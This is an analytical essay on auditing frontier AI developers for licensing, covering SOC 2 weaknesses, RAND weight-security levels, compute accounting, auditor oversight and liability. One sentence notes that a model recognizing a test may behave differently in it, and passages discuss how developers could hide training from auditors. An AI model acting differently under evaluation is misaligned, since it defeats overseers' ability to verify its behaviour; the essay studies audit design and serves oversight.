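Accountants have begun to warn about the quality of SOC 2 reports. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence automatically from a company's systems. The tools can save work, and complete data is often better evidence than screenshots. But the vendors can't sign the reports, so some refer their customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours, and that marketing for referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

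At that speed, an accountant may rely too heavily on asking the client questions, or reuse the same report for every client. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the journal that one could "compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same." Schellman competes with these cheaper firms, as do most of the accountants quoted in the journal's article, but the concern is still plausible. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, one of the vendors, and the article on the new criteria ends with an offer to help readers become "SOC 2 compliant in weeks, not months."

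Contracts between software vendors and accountants can also threaten the accountants' independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns of this risk when an arrangement limits the accountant's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. A developer could then choose a reputable accountant and still get a report shaped by the software vendor.

The AICPA has tightened the peer reviews in which accountants check one another's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners at a firm. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work fails to meet professional standards. A single file often doesn't reveal this, because a copied report can look sensible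 by itself. A licensing authority that receives only one report has the same problem, so it should ask for the accounting firm's latest peer review results.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, of faking its customers' compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarizes the claims as identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls, and certifications outsourced to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers, including the AI company Lovable, have announced that they are moving to rivals. An authority should not treat the accusations as proved on this evidence. Standard templates would be a reasonable explanation for identical wording, but they would not excuse identical tests at companies with different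 risks.

A frontier developer can afford a careful auditor and would probably not buy the cheapest report available, so its suppliers are a bigger worry. A developer might give a small data-labeling firm or a maker of testing tools access to its systems partly because the supplier had a clean SOC 2 report. If that report came from a template, the developer could pass its own audit of supplier management and still give access to a supplier with poor security.

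Nobody knows how often SOC 2 auditors pass companies that should fail. The University of Waterloo panel described academic research on these reports as rare. Among the topics still to study, it listed "fake reports" and the causes of security incidents at companies with SOC 2 reports. A regulator therefore can't calculate how much a clean SOC 2 report should change its opinion of a company, even an ordinary software company.

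### What SOC 2 is still good for

SOC 2 reports are still a useful baseline. They cover routine matters such as whether former staff lose access, whether changes need approval and whether anyone monitors the systems. These matters are important because thieves often need only a stolen password. Most developers would pay for the report anyway to satisfy customers, so an authority could require one at little extra cost.

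The authority would probably learn more from a missing report than from a clean one. Suppose that 98 percent of developers with good basic security could produce a clean SOC 2 report, and 90 percent of those with poor security could too. A clean report would multiply the odds that a developer has good basic security by only 1.09, while failure to produce one would divide them by five. The authority could use SOC 2 to screen out careless applicants, then focus on the security of weights and hardware.

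### What a license tied to security would need

The table lists evidence that would fill the gaps left by a SOC 2 report on a product and shows how much of it auditors can gather today.

| Evidence | What it would add | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A required security level | A stated attacker that the weights must withstand | Yes for lower levels, with specialists |
| Adversarial testing | An attempt to steal the weights | Yes, but private testers can't imitate the strongest states |
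| Site inspection | A check that buildings and machines match the records | Yes, at sites the developer or its suppliers disclose |
| Supplier coverage | Tests of cloud providers and contractors | Yes, if their contracts allow it |
| Computing-use account | Signs of training that the developer has not disclosed | Partly, using the developer's own records |
| Hardware-based verification | Evidence that the developer could not easily alter | No, it needs research and pilots |

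*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, contains the best-known scale for the security of weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
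| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SOC 2 criteria require controls that suit the company's commitments and risks. They don't specify an attacker, so SOC 2 has no equivalent of the middle column, and a clean report can't be converted into a RAND level. A developer with a clean report might be at SL1 for its research clusters and SL3 for its product.

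An authority could use the RAND scale to set different conditions for different models, perhaps SL2 for an ordinary one and SL4 for one that would greatly help someone build a biological weapon. Requiring SL5 would amount to a ban for now, because Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that protection at that level was not yet possible. The dollar figures may also become outdated. AI agents can now carry out real break-ins, so an attack that needed ten experts in 2024 may need fewer today. The authority should regularly update the description of each attacker so that certification reflects what attackers can currently do.

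### Attacks, inspections and suppliers

To test a claim of SL3, an auditor could hire a team with the resources in the table and let it try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights. Some of the team should start with an ordinary researcher's account, since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. Suppose the file is 2,000 gigabytes and the developer says nobody can move more than 10 gigabytes a day out of the cluster. At that rate, one person would need 200 days to remove the file, which would give the security team plenty of time to notice. The testers could check whether the limit works and whether they can get around it, such as by using a backup system or carrying a drive out of the building.

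A test team's failure to steal the weights is limited evidence that they are secure. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an SL3 attacker could steal them, and that a good team would succeed 60 percent of the time if the theft were possible. If the team fails, the authority's estimate should fall to 29 percent. A second failure by an independent team would lower it to 14 percent. Only a few governments have hackers skilled enough to test security at SL4 and SL5, so an authority would need help from an intelligence agency, which might not want to reveal its methods to a developer or an auditor.

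Site inspection is less technical. An inspector can count racks, compare serial numbers with the inventory, look for cables that the network diagrams don't show, and ask to see the drives that staff have recorded as destroyed. Unannounced visits would be much more informative than scheduled ones, because a developer with a week's notice could correct or hide discrepancies. A government that leased land for a data center, as the revoked 2025 order on federal sites envisaged, could include a right to unannounced visits in the lease.

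Inspectors and auditors also need to check the suppliers that hold the weights. When a developer's SOC 2 report carves out its cloud provider, the authority should get the provider's own report and check for gaps between the two. The developer's report might cover January to June while the provider's ended the previous September, or the provider's might omit a data center that opened in March. Each company may also rely on the other for a safeguard that neither provides. If a drive holding weights fails, the developer may assume that the provider shreds it, while the provider assumes that the developer encrypted everything on it. An auditor who examined both companies could ask to see what happened to the last ten failed drives.

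### Accounting for computing use

An auditor would need an account of how a developer used its hardware to search for undisclosed models by comparing the developer's model list with its computing records. The developer would list its chips, calculate how much work they could have done, and show how much of that capacity went to training runs, running models for customers, and experiments, and how much was idle.

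Even a small unexplained remainder could hide the training of a large model, and the largest developers are the hardest to check this way. A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second but running at 40 percent of that speed in practice, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A hidden training run at the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ would use only 8 percent of that total. With a million such chips, it would use 0.8 percent, and the auditor's figures would have to be accurate to within less than 1 percent to reveal it.

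Auditors can already compare the developer's job records with chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills. Electricity records are especially useful when the license concerns public power, because the government may have its own meter readings. If the developer reported that a cluster was idle in August and the meter showed it running at full load, the auditor would have reason to ask for more records. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public information that auditors should be able to see.

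The meter can't show what the chips were doing, so a developer could hide a training run by recording it as customer use. An auditor might catch this by comparing the recorded use with the number of customer requests, or by looking at network traffic, since training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Newer training methods such as reinforcement learning are harder to distinguish from customer use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, and generating those attempts looks a lot like answering customers.

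An account of the developer's own chips would also miss computing that it rented through an affiliate or another company. The auditor could look for unexplained payments, and an authority could require the large cloud providers to confirm how much each developer rented. These checks would probably catch careless omissions and make deliberate ones harder, but they would not reliably catch a developer that planned from the start to conceal its computing and controlled all the records.

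### Verification built into the hardware

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one way to make the records harder to fake. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold in memory, for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights. An inspector could then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each snapshot. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be strong evidence of undisclosed training.

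The inspector would only need to find a few such chips. If a hidden run used 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But the scheme depends on knowing where all the chips are, which requires tracking sales and resales from the factory onward. It also depends on the chips resisting tampering by an owner who has physical access to them and may have years to work on them.

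No auditor can offer this as a routine service today. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research on these methods, and the leading companies to join early pilots. New data centers are probably the best places for these pilots, because engineers can install seals, meters and special firmware before the chips hold anything secret. A government about to grant land, power or controlled chips could make a pilot a condition of the grant, and could agree in advance not to hold faults in the experimental equipment against the developer.

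## Oversight of auditors and the record of financial auditing

An auditor with access to every log and every chip can still do careless work. In financial auditing, laws and institutions make careless work less likely and punishable. Most of them do not yet exist for frontier AI.

### What supports a financial audit opinion

| Support | Audit of a US public company | Frontier AI audit, December 2026 |
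|---|---|---|
| Shared accounting rules | One body of rules for all companies | Missing; developers mostly write their own frameworks |
| Auditing standards | PCAOB standards | Partial: general attestation standards and AEF-1 |
| Licensed professionals | Accountants hold state licenses, and firms register with the PCAOB | Missing; Illinois requires competence but no license |
| Legal duties of the client | Keep accurate books, maintain controls, don't mislead the auditor | Partial: Illinois requires access for auditors and prohibits some false statements |
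| Inspection of auditors | Every year for the largest firms, at least every three years for most others | Missing, apart from accountants' peer reviews |
| Sanctions | Regulators can fine, suspend or bar firms and individuals | Missing, except for licensed accountants |
| Civil liability | Clients and some investors can sue | General contract and negligence law, untested |

US public companies are legally required to keep accurate books, whether or not an auditor examines them, so an auditor who can't find the invoices behind a sale has already found a problem. Frontier developers have no comparable general duty to log every export of their weights, so a missing log may not be a breach unless the developer had promised to keep one.

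An accountant who signs a careless report could also lose their license, a penalty that unlicensed consultants don't face. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarizes a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, which noted that technology consultancies and internal audit teams sell some services described as AI assurance and may not follow accountants' professional standards. The two institutes have an interest in making this point because they want the work for their members.

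### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Most of the American system for overseeing auditors dates from the Enron scandal. Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships run by its own chief financial officer to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of clean opinions from Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a rule that covered only audit fees would have missed more than half of the money.

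Carl Bass, a specialist partner at Andersen, objected to parts of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took Bass off the account after Enron complained. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the PCAOB, said in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that responsibility at Andersen had been spread so widely that the right accounting answer did not reliably prevail even when people knew it.

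Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Accountants had previously policed their own audits of public companies, mainly by reviewing one another's work. The Act gave the job to the PCAOB, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It also made several changes to the audit itself:

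- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires and oversees the auditor.
- The lead partner on an audit must step down after five years.
- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts.
- Managers must assess the company's financial controls each year, and at larger companies the auditor must give an opinion on them too.

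Sarbanes-Oxley removed the consulting income that had made Enron so valuable to Andersen, but an auditor can still lose a large client by being strict. The audited company still pays for the audit, and its directors still choose the auditor. They can keep the same firm for decades because only the audit partner has to change. The PCAOB asked for comments on mandatory firm rotation in 2011 and later dropped the idea.

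### Wirecard

Similar EU reforms took effect in 2016. They limited the consulting that auditors could sell, required listed companies to change audit firms eventually, and strengthened public oversight. They did not stop a large fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company that had received clean opinions from EY for about a decade. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist.

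The money was supposedly in bank accounts controlled by a trustee. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and the trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly. The fraud was exposed after a special investigation by KPMG could not verify the money and two Philippine banks said that documents bearing their names were fake. EY then refused to sign the 2019 accounts.

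Asking a bank to confirm a balance is one of the most basic steps in auditing, so the method needed in the Wirecard case already existed. This single case doesn't prove that the reforms were useless, but it suggests that an overseer should first check whether auditors get important evidence directly from outside parties. For a frontier developer, that would mean asking the cloud provider how much computing power the developer rented, instead of accepting the developer's copies of invoices.

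### What PCAOB inspectors find

The PCAOB's headline figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) defines such a deficiency as a failure serious enough that the firm had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. For example, an auditor might accept the client's valuation of its inventory without testing the data behind it.

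The table gives the six largest firms' rates, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

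Smaller firms tend to do worse. The deficiency rate across all inspected firms was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). In a separate program for brokerage firm audits, inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the audits they selected in 2025, down from over 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

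These numbers measure deficient audits rather than wrong opinions. An auditor who skips a test may still reach the right opinion, because most companies' accounts are roughly accurate. At KPMG, inspectors found eight deficient audits out of 64 and no incorrect opinions. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports one restatement among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms in 2025. The Center speaks for the audit profession, and restatements undercount wrong opinions because they include only errors that someone found and the company corrected.

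In 2025, the PCAOB picked 48 of the 64 KPMG audits because they seemed risky, 12 at random, and four for a team that studies particular topics. Over three years, 31 of KPMG's 139 risk-based selections were deficient (22 percent), compared with five of the other 47 (11 percent). The published rate therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary KPMG audit is deficient, although the numbers are small. None of the 12 random selections in 2025 was deficient, but the chance of that would be 28 percent even if the true rate were 10 percent.

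But inspections can also miss problems. Inspectors read only part of each audit file. They can interview the auditors, but the PCAOB says they have no direct access to the client's managers or books. An auditor who had carefully filed a convincing forged bank document might therefore pass inspection.

The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. If 20 percent of audits lacked enough evidence and inspectors recorded only two in five of those, the published rate would be 8 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) raises the possibility that inspectors recorded fewer of the deficient audits in 2025, when the rate dropped. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and the post puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB gave the previous year's four reports the same date, but the dates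 of the latest ones span nine weeks, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings.

The post calls this speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, but their fault rates stayed above 30 percent, so inspectors have clearly not stopped recording faults in general. An outsider can't tell how much of the fall in fault rates reflects better audits.

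### How many frauds auditors find

Critics of auditing also often cite the share of frauds that external auditors discover first. This share was 2 percent in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners. Tips accounted for 43 percent of discoveries, internal auditors for 15 percent and management review for 13 percent.

Most of these frauds were of a kind that external auditors do little to look for. More than half involved only theft or misuse of the organization's assets, and the median loss across all cases that involved theft was $100,000. Only about 6 percent involved false financial statements, with a median loss of $1 million. Auditors expose a larger share of frauds at large companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that auditors exposed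 about 10 percent.

Even a perfect count of this kind would not give the rate of wrong opinions. Suppose that 300 out of 10,000 companies prepare materially false accounts. Auditors make 200 of them correct the accounts before publication and wrongly sign the other 100. Later, 40 of those 100 frauds come to light, 39 through tips and one through an auditor. Three quite different figures would then be true:

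- Auditors found 2.5 percent of the frauds that became public.
- One percent of all clean opinions were wrong.
- Auditors passed 33 percent of the companies that had tried to publish false accounts.

A licensing authority needs the last figure to work out how much a clean report should change its estimate. Nobody can observe it directly, because undiscovered frauds can't be counted. Dyck, Morse and Zingales came closer in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) by using the collapse of Andersen. Its former clients all had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which should have exposed more of what they had hidden. By comparing the frauds detected at these companies with those detected elsewhere, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

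The same method might eventually work for frontier AI. If an authority required several developers to change auditors in the same year, the breaches the new auditors found in old records would give a rough idea of how much the previous auditors had missed.

### What the public expects and what auditors promise

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit means and what the auditor has agreed to do. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement. They do not promise that the company is well run or that it will survive. When a company collapses and people ask why the auditors did not catch the fraud, the auditors point to these limits. This is sometimes a poor excuse, because the promise covers material misstatements caused by fraud, and Wirecard's missing cash was plainly material.

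The gap between what the public expects of an audit and what the audit covers could be wider for AI. If a developer with a clean report released a model that helped someone carry out an attack, many people would conclude that the auditor had failed. But the auditor might have checked only whether the developer followed its own framework, and might have correctly reported that it did. A licensing authority would add to the confusion if it announced its decision by calling the developer "independently audited". It could instead say which promises the auditor tested and which risks nobody examined.

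### Evidence that oversight improves audits

Researchers have found benefits from inspection. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but this comparison is much better than looking at audits before and after Sarbanes-Oxley.

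Investors also seem to find a company's earnings figures more credible once its auditor is subject to inspection. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used differences in when auditors' inspections began. They found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after their auditors came under the new regime.

Oversight also drives out some auditors. DeFond and Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they were generally of lower quality than those that stayed. Their exit was probably good for investors, since many other firms could take on their clients. Frontier AI has so few auditors that losing even two or three could leave some developers without a suitable one. An overseer might therefore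 have to help weak firms improve before excluding them.

### Where the comparison with money breaks down

A financial auditor can check most important figures against someone else's records. If a company says it has $40 million in a bank or is owed $3 million by a customer, the auditor can ask the bank or the customer to confirm it. Wirecard's auditor neglected such a check for years, but it was available and eventually worked.

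Cloud providers, electricity suppliers and outside testers hold similar records for some claims by AI developers, but no independent party holds them for others, such as a claim that nobody has stolen a developer's weights.

Claims about how a model behaves have no counterparty whose records an auditor could check. But an AI auditor with access to the model can repeat the developer's test, change the wording and run it 10,000 times, whereas a financial auditor can't rerun last year's sales. For a claim such as "the model refuses to help with break-ins," new experiments can partly replace outside records, though a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

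Financial misstatements are also measured in a common unit, money, so an auditor can add a $2 million error in inventory to a $3 million error in sales. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by $586 million, and investors could compare that with the total. An AI developer's breaches, such as a late safety test and an unapproved export of weights, can't be added this way. Expected harm would be the natural unit, but estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of 100, so two honest auditors could rank the same breaches differently. This is a further reason to list in advance the breaches that always count as material.

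Mistakes in financial audits become public over time, because companies that report false profits eventually run short of cash, as Enron and Wirecard did. An AI developer could neglect its safeguards for ten years without a disaster, because the danger was small or because it was lucky. Auditors would learn little from those years, and careless ones would keep their reputations. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore have to create feedback deliberately, for example by planting a breach in a test system, with the developer's agreement, and checking whether the auditor finds it.

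### Proposals for an overseer of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would be free to move at the pace of the private sector, but the government would give final approval to its standards. Accreditation would have several tiers and endorsements for specialties, so a firm could qualify to assess computer security without qualifying to assess biological risks. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of audit quality.

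An accreditor mostly reviews a firm's staff, methods and conflicts of interest before the firm does the work. This would screen out firms with no relevant experience, but EY would have passed any such test while it was auditing Wirecard. An inspector reviews finished audits and can see whether the auditor asked the bank to confirm the client's cash balances. The New York bill of May 2026 provides for accreditation from 2029, but an authority that relies on audit reports also needs inspections.

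An AI overseer modeled on the PCAOB would share some of its weaknesses. PCAOB inspectors review the auditor's file, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat remeasured pollution at the factory. File reviews would be especially weak in Illinois, because developers may restrict what auditors copy and take away. The overseer should have the right to visit the developer and repeat some of the auditor's tests there. It should also publish results for randomly chosen work separately, so that readers can compare results across years.

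Overseeing auditors would be much easier than in finance because there are so few frontier developers. An overseer could re-examine part of every frontier audit each year instead of picking a sample of audits. At the $460,000 per person per year that AVERI budgeted for its own staff, a team of 20 would cost about $9 million a year. Hiring 20 experts would be difficult because auditors and developers recruit from the same small group. The PCAOB conceals clients' names behind labels such as "Issuer A," but this would not hide their identities if there were only six clients. The overseer could instead give the licensing authority the full findings and publish a version without security details.

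Sanctions would be hard to use in a market with only four or five qualified AI auditors. Andersen's collapse reduced the largest accounting firms from five to four, and regulators have had reason to avoid destroying another. The German audit regulator chose a milder penalty for EY in 2023. It fined the firm and individual auditors, with the firm's fine set at €500,000, and barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. An AI overseer could use similar penalties, which would hurt the firm without leaving its existing clients unaudited.

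### The PCAOB's present condition

The PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly an overseer can lose strength. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced most of the board, removing four of its five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9 percent to $362.1 million and its members' pay by roughly half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board approved a further reduction in November, which the SEC still has to approve.

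Enforcement slowed sharply during the change of leadership. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 auditing cases finalized in 2025 before the previous chair left in July and five afterward. The earlier cases accounted for over 98 percent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. The departing chair may well have hurried to finish cases, so these figures probably exaggerate the change in policy.

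The new board has also moved to relax some rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement for the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits mainly to check how that system works. This is reasonable because a handful of audits chosen without statistical sampling is weak evidence about a whole firm. But under Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Unless Congress changes that, the public could learn less about what inspectors find as inspections shift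 toward quality control. Logothetis says the board does not intend to make its reports less transparent.

A legislature that creates an overseer for AI auditors could protect it as it would a levy-funded pool, by fixing its income and its directors' terms in law, and could require it to publish every inspection. These measures would not fully protect the overseer from a government determined to weaken it. A licensing authority should therefore check the overseer's recent record, including how many audits it re-examined and how many firms it penalized, before relying on its approval of an auditor.

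### What liability would do

Lawsuits can punish careless auditors and give other firms a reason to check a client's documents, even when the regulator is weak. Colonial Bank, an American bank, collapsed in 2009 after a fraud in which it had paid for mortgages that did not exist or that others already owned. A federal judge found its auditor, PwC, negligent and in 2018 ordered it to pay $625 million. PwC settled for $335 million the next year.

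The strength of this incentive depends on how much the auditor could lose. Suppose extra testing would cut the chance that an auditor wrongly passes an AI developer from 10 to 4 percent, and each wrong report costs the auditor an average of $10 million in damages. The auditor should then be willing to spend up to $600,000 on the testing. If a wrong report caused an average of $1 billion of harm to the public, the same testing would be worth $60 million to society. Raising the damages would narrow this gap, but only up to the amount the auditor or its insurer could pay, and a nonprofit with 40 employees can't pay $335 million.

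Courts also limit who can sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, because the lender was not the firm's client. Judge Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Many states now let people sue if the auditor knew they would rely on the report. A licensing authority named as an intended user might then have a claim, but members of the public harmed by a stolen model would probably find it much harder to sue the auditor. Some countries also cap damages. When Wirecard failed, German law capped a negligent auditor's liability for a listed company at €4 million, or about 0.2 percent of the missing cash. Germany later raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

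Heavy liability could also make reports less useful. An auditor afraid of lawsuits might decline to say whether a developer's safeguards are adequate and report only narrow facts, such as that 40 exports had two signatures. It might also fill the report with qualifications, or turn down the riskiest developers, which need auditing most. Developers can sue too, so liability would push an auditor toward leniency if it expected a developer to bring an expensive claim over an unfavorable report but thought the victims of a wrong clean report would probably never sue.

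Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices. This would protect an auditor who repeated the required tests and honestly misjudged the result, but not one who never asked for the export logs. The condition requires detailed standards, since a court would otherwise have little to judge the auditor's work against. If the standards were weak, they would also protect auditors who did poor work. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting the audit's minimum scope in law, so that an auditor can't avoid the hard questions, and by denying protection to anyone who conceals a known breach or signs without doing the required tests.

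## Using an audit report in a licensing decision

Before deciding whether a frontier developer may release its next model, a licensing authority has to get the auditor's whole report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body in Illinois has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives and, "in some cases," to regulators. A licensing authority should receive it in every case, because it can't weigh findings it hasn't read.

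The table shows what redaction could do to three invented findings.

| Full version | Redacted version | What the authority no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| "For nine days in May, any of 300 researchers could copy the full model." | "We found a deviation in access controls." | How much was exposed, and for how long |
| "The safeguard failed in 14 of 2,000 attempts, all using one method." | "The safeguard failed in some attempts." | Whether one repair would fix it |
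| "We asked for the logs of Cluster C and did not receive them." | Nothing | That the auditor never saw the logs |

Deleting the sentence about Cluster C would do the most damage, because the authority wouldn't know to ask about it. Requiring developers to mark every deletion would help, even if the deleted text stayed secret.

An authority that stored full reports on six developers would be an attractive target for spies. Its staff could read the most sensitive pages at each developer's office and keep only notes, but they would need enough on file to defend the licensing decision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering letting developers challenge a blocked release in federal court, in which case a judge would have to see the evidence in private.

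The authority should also question the auditor without the developer in the room. Much of what it needs to learn will not be in the final text:

- What did you ask for and not receive?
- What did you change after the developer read your draft?
- Did anyone on your team disagree with the conclusion?
- Who chose the items you tested, and how many were there?
- What change at the company would make you withdraw the conclusion?

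The question about the draft matters because Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. An authority that has both the draft and the final report can see whether the developer corrected a date or persuaded the auditor to drop a finding. The question about disagreement would have been useful at Andersen, where a specialist partner objected to Enron's accounting and investors never heard about it.

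### Refused access and qualified reports

A developer's refusal to show the auditor something is evidence of non-compliance, and the evidence is stronger when the developer has less legitimate reason to refuse. Suppose the authority puts the chance that a developer complies at 0.70. If 10 percent of compliant developers and 40 percent of non-compliant ones would refuse a request, a refusal lowers the estimate to 0.37. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the files on the developer's premises and take nothing away. If only 2 percent of compliant developers would still refuse, but 40 percent of non-compliant ones would, a refusal lowers the estimate to 0.10. Before treating a refusal as strong evidence of non-compliance, the authority should therefore ask whether the auditor offered a safer way to see the material.

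The licensing authority should respond to a qualified audit report in proportion to the finding. It should publish its planned responses in advance so that it doesn't have to negotiate each one.

| What the auditor reports | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|
| A contained breach that the developer has fixed | Grant the license on condition that the auditor retests within 60 days |
| A contained breach that remains open | Delay the activity it affects |
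| Missing evidence on an important point | Delay until the auditor or the authority's own staff obtain it |
| Breaches throughout the company, or deliberate deception | Refuse the license or suspend it |

Suspending a license is awkward when millions of people already use the model. An authority that could only switch off the whole service would probably never do so. A threat to stop the next training run, or the export of weights to new sites, would be more credible because existing customers would keep their service.

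Graded responses also make auditors more likely to report honestly. If a developer automatically lost its license over any qualification, an auditor who found six missing signatures would be under great pressure to call them immaterial.

### How a true conclusion goes out of date

Suppose an auditor thoroughly tests the earlier claim that a model will not help anyone break into a hospital's computers, and correctly finds in March that it holds. The developer then gives the model a tool for running programs in April, loosens a filter in May because customers complain that the model refuses innocent questions, and releases a new model under the same product name in June. By July the March conclusion might be badly wrong, even though nobody lied.

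An audit report's conclusion can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. Someone might publish a new way around the safeguards, or other companies might sell tools that turn a harmless answer into a working attack.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by November it had also released Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. An auditor who finished at the end of January would have examined none of the four as a released product. If a developer releases a new model every three months, the model examined in an annual audit will be the newest for only a quarter of the year, and less if the auditor takes time to write the report.

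Small monthly risks of change add up quickly. If each month brings a 10 percent chance of a change that would overturn an audit's conclusion, the conclusion has a 73 percent chance of still holding after three months and a 28 percent chance after a year.

Annual audits still suit the parts of a company that change slowly. For example, whether the safety team can stop a release or whether the board reads incident reports will probably not change every quarter. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic deep audits of governance and safety culture with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

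### Keeping a conclusion current

The easiest remedy is for the auditor to state what the conclusion depends on. For the hospital claim, the auditor might write: "This conclusion applies to version 4.2 with the March filters and no ability to run programs. It lapses if any of these changes, or on September 30." An authority could check most of that in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include such conditions.

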